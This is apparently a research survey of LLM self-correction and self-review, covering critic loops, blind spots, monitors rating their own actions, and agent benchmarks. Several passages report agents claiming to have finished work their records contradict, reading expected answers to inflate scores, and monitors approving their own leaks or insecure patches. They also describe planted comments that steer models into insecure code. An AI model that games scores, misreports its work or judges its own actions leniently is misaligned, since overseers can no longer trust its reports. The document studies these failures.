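In 1,000 attempts at Game of 24, GPT-4 would get 50 right and 950 wrong. When checking its own answers, it would accept about 40 of the right ones (79%) and about 99 of the wrong ones (only 10%). Because there are so many more wrong answers, they would still make up 71% of those it accepts. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepts a larger share of wrong answers, but the plans it accepts are far more likely to be correct because it gets more of them right in the first place.

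These percentages are estimates, because Stechly and colleagues measured the 5% on 100 of the harder Game of 24 puzzles but measured the checker on puzzles of all difficulties. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the figures illustrate how the rates combine but don't predict what a current agent would do.

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the main fault was false rejection. The loop rejected about 96% and 97% of correct solutions, respectively, went on to worse attempts, and mostly ran out of rounds. This failure is wasteful but not silent, unless the harness returns the last attempt, as the tutorial's loop does.

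A checker that rejects most answers can also be unreliable when it approves one. The graph-colouring checker approved 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones. In Aksu's terms, approval multiplied the odds of correctness by about 0.65, so an approved colouring was, if anything, less likely to be right than an unchecked one. The counts are too small to be sure that approval was a sign of an incorrect colouring, but it clearly wasn't evidence of a correct one.

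The written criticisms were unreliable too. In graph colouring, GPT-4 cited connections that didn't exist and often missed the pair of points that broke the rule. When it judged expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%, so it sometimes did the sum correctly and still returned the wrong verdict.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the early optimism about self-correction rested on the idea from computational complexity that, for many problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, finding a valid colouring can take a very long search, but a program can check one by comparing the two colours at the ends of each connection. If language models worked the same way, they would have a generation-verification gap on every such problem.

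Stechly and colleagues reject the inference that a problem requiring less work is easier for a language model. The amount of work matters for a system that carries out the procedure. They think a language model does something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what it has seen. If so, a task isn't easier for the model just because a short procedure for it exists.

Their results fit this view well in two domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4's verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but 76.4% of the colourings it judged were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored higher. The two versions of Blocksworld are a better comparison because they have the same rules and differ only in their names. A checker that followed a procedure would not be affected by what the actions are called, but disguising the names raised GPT-4's false rejection rate from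 15% to 97%.

Even so, this evidence doesn't show that self-checking fails in general. In Game of 24, GPT-4 was much better at judging answers than at finding them, as the classical argument predicts. The experiments also tested GPT-4 only with particular prompts, and a model that doesn't follow a checking procedure unprompted may be able to follow one that the prompt spells out.

### A critic with a checking procedure

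In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had a model check its plans using only its own judgement. Their critic prompt lists every action in the planning task, with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The prompt instructs the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check the conditions, and write down the resulting state. The loop stops when the model judges a plan correct. Otherwise, it adds the plan and the criticism to the prompt for the next attempt.

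Self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. On problems with up to seven blocks, Gemini's score rose from 57.2% to 79.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques, the loop did almost as well as one with a real plan validator. The critic's mistakes must therefore have been at least partly random rather than systematic.

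Self-critique did not help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, on Blocksworld. On a harder set of delivery-planning problems, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 18.9% to 32.8%, but two thirds of the plans were still wrong. The experiment also had a little outside help, because some Blocksworld runs included eight worked examples of checking, and the researchers used a plan validator to confirm the verdicts in them. No validator judged the plans during the loop itself, so the claim of intrinsic self-correction is mostly fair.

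Because the models and prompts both differ from those in the GPT-4 study, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But the result does show that a language model can usefully judge its own plans. It also shows that the critic needed a complete statement of the rules and a way of applying them. The critic in the deployment example had the rules in its prompt but no instruction to compare the replicas with the CPU limit.

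### CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that goes beyond planning and covers 11 correction methods and seven sets of questions. The scores below are averages over several models, using about 100 questions from each set. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and does not review its answer. In RCI, it looks for problems in its answer and tries to improve it. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), it writes questions about its draft, answers them separately, and then revises the draft.

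| Average accuracy | GSM8K | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 86.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 18.6% |
| Chain of thought | 92.0% | 72.6% | 78.0% | 16.5% |
| RCI | 87.0% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 20.0% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| CoVe | 92.2% | 79.3% | 78.5% | 37.4% |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 19.3% |
| Reflexion with tools | 89.9% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 26.9% |

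Self-Refine and CoVe now help on average in most of these tests, which contradicts a general rule that intrinsic self-correction lowers accuracy. But the objections from 2023 still explain much of the table. RCI and Reflexion, the two methods that the 2023 paper criticised for relying on correct answers, do poorly here. RCI makes little difference, and Reflexion without tools does serious harm. Reflexion with tools does much better, but in an example run that Tie and colleagues print, the model receives feedback from the environment that its answer is correct. If this happened throughout the experiment, part of the gain again comes from using correct answers to decide when to stop.

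The objection about prompts also holds. On GSM8K, plain chain of thought does about as well as the best correction methods. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 79.1% to 97.4%, while Self-Refine raised it to 98.2%. But on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, Self-Refine leads chain of thought by nine points.

The biggest gain, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, is the least convincing. These questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model scored less than that with the plain prompt. Unless the researchers left out the options, something other than ignorance probably lowered that score, such as answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. A second round could fix such a problem without correcting any reasoning.

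Tie and colleagues also counted corrected and spoiled answers separately. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet right and wrong answers to three of the harder question sets. With CoVe, it corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. Under the formula for repeated revision, accuracy would approach a limit of about 84% at those rates. With RARR, a method that looks up evidence with a search engine, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, and the limit would be about 91%.

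CoVe left 59% of wrong answers wrong. This figure matters more for silent failure, because a user would receive those answers as reviewed work. CorrectBench doesn't record whether the model noticed a problem in them and failed to fix it, or checked them and found no problem.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are further trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often check and revise their work as they go. Tie and colleagues conclude that such models gain little from an added correction loop because they already do much of what the loop would do.

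CorrectBench supports this only weakly, though it is plausible. It tested the correction methods on two models that it classes as reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are more typical of the class, only without correction. DeepSeek-V3 is a general chat model that learned some of its reasoning patterns from R1. With Self-Refine, it gained 4 points on GSM8K, 11 on AQUA (a set of algebra questions) and 20 on GPQA, and stayed level on MATH. With CoVe, it lost 12 points on MATH and 9 on HumanEval. The average effect is small, but there are large effects in both directions, and the choice of method seems to matter more than the type of model.

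QwQ-32B gained a lot, which doesn't fit the conclusion. However, its first answers scored only 63% on GSM8K, where the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 82%, and 20% on HumanEval. Scores that low for a reasoning model again suggest a problem with the form of the answers. CoVe raised the model's GSM8K score to 94%, which is about what one would expect its first answers to score.

The comparison Cai and colleagues published in September 2026 adds no newer measurements. Their table compares intrinsic self-correction with external verification in five cases, and external verification does better in all of them. But four of the rows repeat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results from the 2023 paper and from Stechly and colleagues. The fifth is on code repair, where GPT-4 succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from a person. The "external" column also combines different kinds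 of help: the correct answer in two rows, a sound validator in two, and a person in one. Of these, a team could normally build only the validator into an unattended agent.

Cai and colleagues write that the results are specific to particular models, prompts and tasks. They take seriously the possibility that models such as DeepSeek-R1 have learned some checking and revision in training, but they consider it an open question whether that checking stays reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task.

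Several of the older results therefore no longer hold in general. Asking a model to review its work does not always lower its accuracy, and GPT-4's failures at critiquing plans do not carry over to later models with better instructions. Correct answers can still leak into the loop, and any loop still needs to be compared with a good first prompt. Neither CorrectBench's accuracy scores nor the 2026 table shows how often a current reasoning model approves its own violation of an unfamiliar rule.

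## Why does a model miss in review what it got wrong in writing?

When a critic approves output that breaks a rule, it may not have the rule, or it may fail to apply it. The loop fails silently in both cases, but the remedies differ. A fresh session can't supply a missing fact, and repeating a rule does little if the model never starts to check. The critic may also miss a requirement because nothing in the output corresponds to it, or because the conversation that produced the work influences the review.

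### Errors the reviewer shares

When the same model writes and reviews, it brings the same misunderstandings to both jobs. Suppose a house rule requires a health check's timeout to be shorter than its interval, but the model interprets the rule as allowing equal values. It sets both to ten seconds. In review, it compares the two numbers and finds that they satisfy the rule.

One way to test for this is to show a model its own uncorrected errors as someone else's work. If it now catches an error, it already had the knowledge to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this test on mistakes in mathematics and factual answers, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The missed errors don't all prove a gap in knowledge, because a model can miss an error in someone else's text for other reasons, and it can state a rule correctly and still break it. But the result limits how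 much improvement to expect from changing only the apparent author.

In a related finding, reasoning models can reach a correct answer without correcting an error in their written reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. On GSM8K problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning ended at a wrong result. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while the fourth model, Qwen3 4B, did so in 42.7%.

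The models rarely recovered from mistakes of their own. The smallest R1 model reasoned its way to a wrong result in 17.5% of its ordinary GSM8K runs, and in only about one in nine of those did it still give the right answer. For the other three models the share was between 5% and 9%. (The paper quotes a recovery rate of 1.9% for the smallest R1 model, but that is a share of all runs, including those with nothing to recover from.)

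The comparison isn't quite fair, because Phan and colleagues inserted errors into easy and hard problems alike, while a model's own mistakes are concentrated in the hard ones. Still, a gap in understanding that affects both writing and review would produce this pattern. The model can catch an inserted error because it conflicts with what the model can work out from the question, but when the model misreads the question, the rest of its answer is consistent with the misreading.

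### The same error in the model's answer and in the user's message

Tsui designed the main experiment to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. The same wrong statement appears either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the 3 was in its own answer.

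The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 introduced a reasoning mistake, and 448 solutions with genuine mistakes by language models. The blind spot is

1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message)

so a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui found an average of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. On tasks in logic and in keeping track of objects the average was 62.8%. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

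The experiment largely measures whether a model starts checking unprompted, since nobody asked it to check anything, so these figures are not a critic's false acceptance rate. A self-correction loop explicitly asks the critic to find fault, which should remove part of the problem. The errors were also planted, and Tsui warns that the size of the blind spot reflects the controlled design and does not estimate how often deployed models fail to correct themselves. The speaker and the position in the conversation also change together, because the model responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but must correct an error in its own answer within the same turn.

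Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", several ordinary models did about as well as their reasoning counterparts:

| Correct final answers after a planted error | Ordinary model | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
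| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

So the models had the knowledge they needed to correct most of these errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that treated every answer as wrong would score well. The table doesn't show whether "Wait" would also turn correct answers into wrong ones, as "Are you sure?" did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

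### Explanations of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the missed errors to training data that rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. People write polished example answers, and the people who rate answers prefer polished ones. The median number of correction words, such as "Wait" or "However", was zero in the usual collections of example answers, but 30 and 170 in two collections of reasoning-model output. Part of this difference is probably because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers.

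A fine-tuning experiment gives better support. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the GSM8K items, the original model's blind spot of 97.1% means that it corrected at most 2.9% of the errors in its own answers, and after training it corrected 36.3%. The blind spot is a ratio that would also shrink if the model got worse at correcting users, but that can't fully explain the drop, given this improvement. More than 98% of the traces were not mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

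This shows that training on corrections can reduce the blind spot, but it doesn't show that a lack of them caused it. The Qwen3 models complicate the explanation. Their training covered both a reasoning mode and an ordinary mode, yet they still have the blind spot in the ordinary mode. Seeing corrections in training is evidently not enough if the format of the conversation doesn't trigger the habit of correcting errors.

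In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui compared the internal activations when an error was in the user's message with those when it was in the model's own answer. The average difference between the two cases gives a direction that seems to represent whose turn it is. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in their own answers, while a random shift of the same size mostly did not. Adding "Wait" also helps models correct their errors, but it hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

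Phan and colleagues took activations from runs in which a model recovered from an inserted error without mentioning it, and subtracted the activations from ordinary correct runs. Adding the resulting "critique vector" to a model's activations made it better at identifying errors, and subtracting the vector made it worse. In the largest R1 model, the words most closely associated with the vector include "Wait", "however" and "but". This fits Tsui's view that models have the ability to correct themselves but need something to trigger it. However, the vector comes from inserted arithmetic errors, which models handle far better than their own, so it is weak evidence about cases where a model has misread a task-specific constraint.

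A third account is purely mathematical and much less convincing. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state that grows or shrinks as the text continues. They claim that the blind spot arises exactly when the growth factor ρ (the spectral radius of a product of matrices) is at least 1. A correction word then works if its relative effect on the state, κ, satisfies

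κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would remove the blind spot. The formula therefore can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However". A worse problem is that the proof requires κ to be *below* the threshold for the disturbance to shrink, but the theorem states the opposite. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within about 3%, but a good fit doesn't correct the derivation. The training-data account has the best support of the three.

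### Monitors that rate their own actions

Research on AI monitors comes closer to what happens in a loop, because a monitor is explicitly asked for a judgement. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and tool actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the user supplied the patch or action in a fresh conversation. In a second version, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote and rated the work within one response.

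The researchers compared GPT-5's ratings of its own patches for real software issues with test results. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning it put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one go, or about 8 and 11 wrongly ordered pairs in 100. An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging code without running it, so the drop is more informative than the absolute scores.

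Ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones, so a larger share of wrong patches would clear any fixed pass mark. In one test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that led models to write insecure patches. A monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the set-up implied that the monitor had written it. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after apparently committing the leak itself.

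Telling the model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Placing the text in the model's own earlier turn often wasn't enough to make it lenient either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code placed this way, AUROC stayed at 0.99. The leniency was strongest when the model had written the text itself, although some remained for other people's text in the computer-use scenarios. A team that tests its critic on fixed examples written by people or another model can therefore miss most of the problem.

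These results are slightly at odds with Tsui's, where text that the models hadn't written produced a large effect. The absence of any request to check may explain some of the difference. Tsui also found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, but when Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about the risk of its code, it didn't consistently become less lenient. Correcting a slip in the middle of an answer and grading finished work may be different skills.

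The harness can easily address this in practice by putting the work into a new conversation before asking for a review. It is uncertain how much this helps in a long agent session, because the experiments used simple prompts and short exchanges.

### Requirements with nothing to show for them

A missing step is harder to catch in review than a wrong number, because the reviewer has to work out that something should be there. *Agent Refactor Reporting*, an October 2026 study from assay, a framework for running experiments on agents, measured how often agents manage this. The study used refactors (changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does) from a company's production software.

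The researchers removed one behavioural check from a finished refactor. They gave agents the resulting code and the log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the check.

| What the agents reviewed | Sessions that restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new modules, with old and new side by side in the log | 36 of 36 |
| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
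| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |

Agents that missed the omission often declared the work complete. On the longer rewrite, agents restored the missing check in 8 of 51 sessions when it was part of the old behaviour, but in none of 23 when it was part of a new fix, perhaps because the old code had no version of the check to compare against.

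Agents may compare old and new code piece by piece and notice a gap only where the pieces line up. The 11 out of 11 result supports this, and length is an unlikely explanation, since agents did about equally badly on both rewrites. But the sessions don't isolate the effect of a visible counterpart, a limitation acknowledged in the study. Moving code differs from rewriting it in other ways, and a rewrite that keeps one rule for each old check may be easier to follow. Only two models were tested on that version.

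The design can't separate omission from leniency either. The researchers wanted to learn whether agents trust their own earlier "done" more than a teammate's, but they didn't get an answer. In a real refactor that had shipped with an omission, agents restored the missing check in 0 of 11 sessions, but the experiment didn't let them edit the files that a correct repair required. Their verdicts are better evidence, because they could still have reported the gap, and 10 of the 11 called the work complete.

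If aligning requirements with output is what matters, a critic should do better when given a list of requirements and told to find the part of the output that meets each one. A missing refund or unwritten field would then show up as a requirement with no matching output. Bohnet and colleagues' critic had a similar list of actions and conditions, but they tested it on plans rather than omissions.

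A reviewer can miss a visible fault, especially in a patch that looks plausible. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Hu (2026) examined unneeded code in agents' patches, meaning code that can be removed without making the task's tests fail. When asked to audit their own changes for unneeded code, agents found 36% of it, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. All of the unneeded code was present in the patches, so omission can't be the only reason that self-review misses faults.

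### The surrounding conversation

When a model reviews its work, the conversation may already contain long instructions, abandoned drafts and a reason for every decision. This material could lead the model to defend the work or to overlook the one requirement that matters. Either would be a reason to review in a fresh session, even if the model were not especially lenient towards its own output.

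*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four kinds of review by Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real errors.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | 27.1% |
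| Fresh session, work and original prompt | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 21.7% |

The review in a fresh session that saw only the work beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The paper's first version had reported a clear advantage over both. For the second version, Song rechecked the records and excluded one of the three single-review runs, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over the single review would still have been significant.

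The remaining records don't include the model's raw output, so nobody can check them either. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, which could have affected the reviews and the scoring. The fresh session came first in only one of the three runs. The study therefore deserves little weight, even for the comparison that survived. Khullar and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for moving a review elsewhere, though they concern the effect of the model's own output more than that of a long history.

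A fresh session can also hide task-specific constraints from the reviewer. Song's fresh reviewer saw only the work, so it couldn't check any rule that appeared only in the original instructions. It found 13% of the errors that concerned whether the work would function in its intended setting, compared with 18% for the single review in the same session. That difference is small and untested, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A harness that moves the review to a fresh session has to include the task's rules, preferably without the drafts and justifications. Song's reviewers who received the original prompt did no better overall, but the records are too weak to be evidence against including the rules.

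Song also describes using fresh sessions to review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables, but it missed wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. A later session that focused on the references caught them. The first published version still credited Tsui's paper with two percentages that don't appear in it. Song removed them after checking every citation against its source.

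## Can work satisfy the model's own check and still miss the objective?

A critic may check its own work carefully and strictly and still approve the wrong output, because it can judge the work only by its own interpretation of the task, which may differ from what the user needs.

### What the task allows and what the check passes

Every task has a set of acceptable outputs, *T*, and every check has a set of outputs it would pass, *C*. Outputs in *T* but not in *C* are false rejections. Outputs in *C* but not in *T* are silent failures, because they are wrong but the check passes them.

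For the deployment configuration, *T* contains the files that satisfy the schema and both house rules and configure the service the user asked for. The critic that checked only for reasonable values had a much larger *C*. The ten-line function rejects every file that breaks a house rule, but its *C* still includes the file that configures checkout when the user asked for payments.

The false acceptance rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that land in *C*, so it depends on which mistakes the model makes as well as on how much the two sets differ. Random slips may mostly fall outside *C*, where the check catches them. But if a model writes and checks with the same misunderstanding, nearly all of its wrong outputs land in *C*, even when the two sets differ only slightly. A critic tested on random errors can therefore look far more reliable than it will be on the model's own errors.

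### Agreement between code and test

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug fix in Django, a web framework for Python. Any `real_apps` argument that a caller supplied had to be a set. The function below is a simplified version of the first patch from an agent that misread this requirement. The test is invented and follows the same misreading.

```python
def check_real_apps(real_apps):
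    if real_apps:
        assert isinstance(real_apps, set)

def test_rejects_a_list():
    with pytest.raises(AssertionError):
        check_real_apps(["admin"])
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the function skips the type check for `[]` and accepts it. The check should run "whenever a caller supplies" a list, but the patch runs it only when the list contains something. The test passes because it supplies a list with one item, and the function raises the expected error. Tests with two or ten items would also pass, but they wouldn't show that the patch handles an empty list.

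In the real case, a separate agent wrote the test without seeing the patch. The test exposed the empty-list bug, and the repairing agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`. Using a separate agent helps because it hasn't already committed to a solution, but Tao and colleagues point out that two agents can still share a mistaken interpretation.

A model's plan may restate the rule, its code may follow the plan and its review may approve the code, all based on one reading of the prompt. Agreement among the three shows that the model applied that reading consistently. Checking whether the reading is right requires information from outside the loop, such as the user's answer to a question or a test from someone who knows the requirement.

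Repeated samples can also agree with each other and still miss the objective. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, had GPT-5 answer a planning request repeatedly until two consecutive answers reached a similarity score of 0.85. They treat this as a sign of stability and warn that it doesn't guarantee correctness. GPT-5 also scored the similarity, which they acknowledge risks circular approval. Voting among samples has the same limit, since the most common answer may rest on a misreading of the request.

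### Five ways for the sets to come apart

| Why the check passes wrong work | Example with the deployment configuration |
|---|---|
| Nobody stated the rule | The prompt leaves out the minimum CPU limit |
| The model misread the rule | It takes "shorter than the interval" to allow equal values |
| The rule depends on facts the model cannot see | The company has only three processor cores left in its quota |
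| The rule concerns the process | A colleague had to approve the change before the agent deployed it |
| A more visible goal won | The user asked for lower costs, so the agent cut the CPU limit below the minimum |

The CommonGen-Hard experiments already showed the effect of an unstated rule. Evidence on the other causes is more mixed, and a single failure can have several causes.

### Rules that models state and then break

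In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six engineering rules each. Separate model calls wrote a design, wrote the code, and audited the code against the rules. A program then scored the code by searching it for patterns. In each task, four rules were conventional and two went against how models usually write such code. Over 247 completed runs, compliance was 99.8% for the conventional rules and 90.5% for the others.

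Most of the 47 failures came from two web-interface tasks. In one, 17 of 21 programs did not follow the instruction to use CSS Modules, which keep a page's styling in a separate file. In the other, 19 of 21 contained styles written directly into the code, which the task prohibited. The CSS Modules task also required a single output file, so some of its failures reflect a conflict between rules. When rules conflict, *T* is empty, and the only correct result is for the agent to report that it failed.

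Tang reports that models stated rules correctly in their plans and then violated them in code, though this observation rests on few cases. A small follow-up gives some support to the claim that the plans stated the rules correctly. The model writing the code complied about as well when it received only the design as when it also received the original rules, so the design must have carried the rules over fairly accurately.

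Another follow-up banned eight common Python tools and techniques. Seven of the bans caused no failures, but all nine programs violated the ban on the `urllib` library in the same way. They fetched web pages by a lower-level method, as intended, but parsed web addresses with `urllib.parse`, which is part of the banned library. Tang attributes this mainly to habit and partly to the breadth of the ban. It also looks like the ban was misread as covering only requests. A critic that misread it the same way would approve the code, but searching the code for the library's name would reveal the violation.

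The study's claim that models overestimate their compliance is much weaker. Tang compares the auditing model's estimate of 96.3% with the scoring program's 95.0%. But 95.0% matches the 73 failures counted before Tang corrected several bugs in the scoring program. The corrected count of 47 failures in 1,482 checks gives 96.8%, slightly above the auditing model's estimate, so many of the 29 verdicts that seemed too lenient may have been right. A much larger overestimate in an earlier run came from a platform fault that returned 18 identical files.

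The totals are a poor measure of an auditor, because one that approved everything would have reported 100%, only about three points too high, without catching a single violation.

### Wrong assumptions about raw data

An agent that prepares data for analysis has to make assumptions about what the files contain. Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* gives the example of a file listing the members of the S&P 500 share index, with all the companies for a given date in one comma-separated cell. An agent that reads only the first name in each cell would produce a normal-looking table of monthly returns that follows one company instead of the index. Rereading the table would not reveal the mistake, because the evidence is in the source file.

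DiscRun-Bench, published in 2026, contains ten groups of data-preparation tasks with hidden problems of this kind. It scores whether the data are correct and, separately, whether the agent warned the user about the problems. If the agent gives a warning, the failure isn't silent, even though the data are still wrong.

Claude Haiku 4.5 raised 57% of the problems that the prompt didn't mention and 76% of those that the prompt directed it to. So stating a requirement helps, but many failures remain. The kind of problem also made a large difference. Haiku missed only 1 of 19 cases in which units needed converting, but all 18 in which a file's format didn't match its documentation. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of its 19 unit problems, but 18 of its 19 format mismatches.

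Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Haiku in a loop that planned the task, ran the agent, verified the answer and retried if verification failed. The share of problems it raised increased from 74% to 90%, and its average score from 0.71 to 0.90. They went through the records of the runs to divide up the gain in score:

| Source of the change | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| Planning before the run | +0.103 |
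| Accepting answers with a minor formatting fault | +0.087 |
| Self-critique and retry | +0.011 |
| Tasks on which the loop did worse | −0.019 |

Self-critique and retry account for only about 6% of the gain, which makes sense because the verifying model was given the submitted answer and a format check result but didn't go back to the data. Planning raised questions about the files while the agent could still investigate them. Nearly half the gain came from handling answers more tolerantly, which is unrelated to catching wrong assumptions.

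The division is an estimate, because Chen and Arifuzzaman did not rerun the loop with each part removed. They also made the full comparison only on Haiku, and two weaker models gained nothing from the loop. These results don't show that review contributes 6% in general. A reviewer that could run its own queries on the source files might contribute much more.

### The right result by the wrong route

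In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in agent runs that the benchmark τ-bench had counted as successes. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and judges success mainly by the final state of the database. They still counted a run as a success only if it also met six conditions. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe that policy accurately, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the user's wishes and answer the user's questions.

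| | Successes counted by τ-bench | Successes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation. Checking the extra conditions also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral in the shop.

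These percentages overstate how often agents broke a required procedure, since many of the violations were false statements to the customer. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and found that actions against policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Mistral's most common fault was misreporting data, such as getting a refund calculation wrong. Such errors also matter to customers, but a check on the order of the agent's actions wouldn't catch them.

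GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The manual review confirmed about 94% to 95% of the violations it flagged, so false alarms were rare. But the reviewers checked only flagged runs, so the review couldn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed or whether it judged its own runs leniently. Khullar and colleagues' results give reason to suspect some leniency, which may partly explain GPT-5's lead.

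*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect outcome scores on the benchmark's successor. Some were minor. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply, such as correctly adding $248 and $259, without calling the calculator tool as the rules required. An operator might reasonably ignore that but not a skipped authorisation, so counting violations alone does little to measure harm.

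*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* distinguishes false success from cases where the database is correct and only the record of the run shows a violation.

### Giving way to a more visible goal

A model may understand a rule and still favour a more visible goal, such as passing the examples it has been given. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents to a written requirement, then tested these on cases the builders hadn't seen. The builders often fitted their work to the visible cases and delivered programs that looked complete but did not work. They also claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this.

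This fits the idea that a visible goal displaces the real one, but it doesn't establish a trade-off, because a builder that couldn't solve the general problem would produce the same evidence. Freeman and colleagues saw something similar in a system they ran for building equipment and business software. Given long prompts with many requirements, the model silently dropped some and returned a plan with all the expected parts. They don't report how many times this happened, and the model may simply have lost track of the requirements.

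The clearest examples come from agents that can access the scoring material. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), some agents found earlier evaluation results in their workspace and read the expected answers. Those runs scored 100%, compared with 35% to 89% for clean runs. The agents met the visible goal of a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure.

### Do tests written by the agent help?

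*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. An issue counts as solved if the agent's work passes hidden tests. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

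Models differ in too many ways for that comparison to show much, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every issue and solved 359, the same number as before, although 27 of these were issues it had previously failed. Gemini 3 Pro, also asked for tests, solved five fewer than before. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, when told not to write tests, solved 13 and 9 fewer, respectively.

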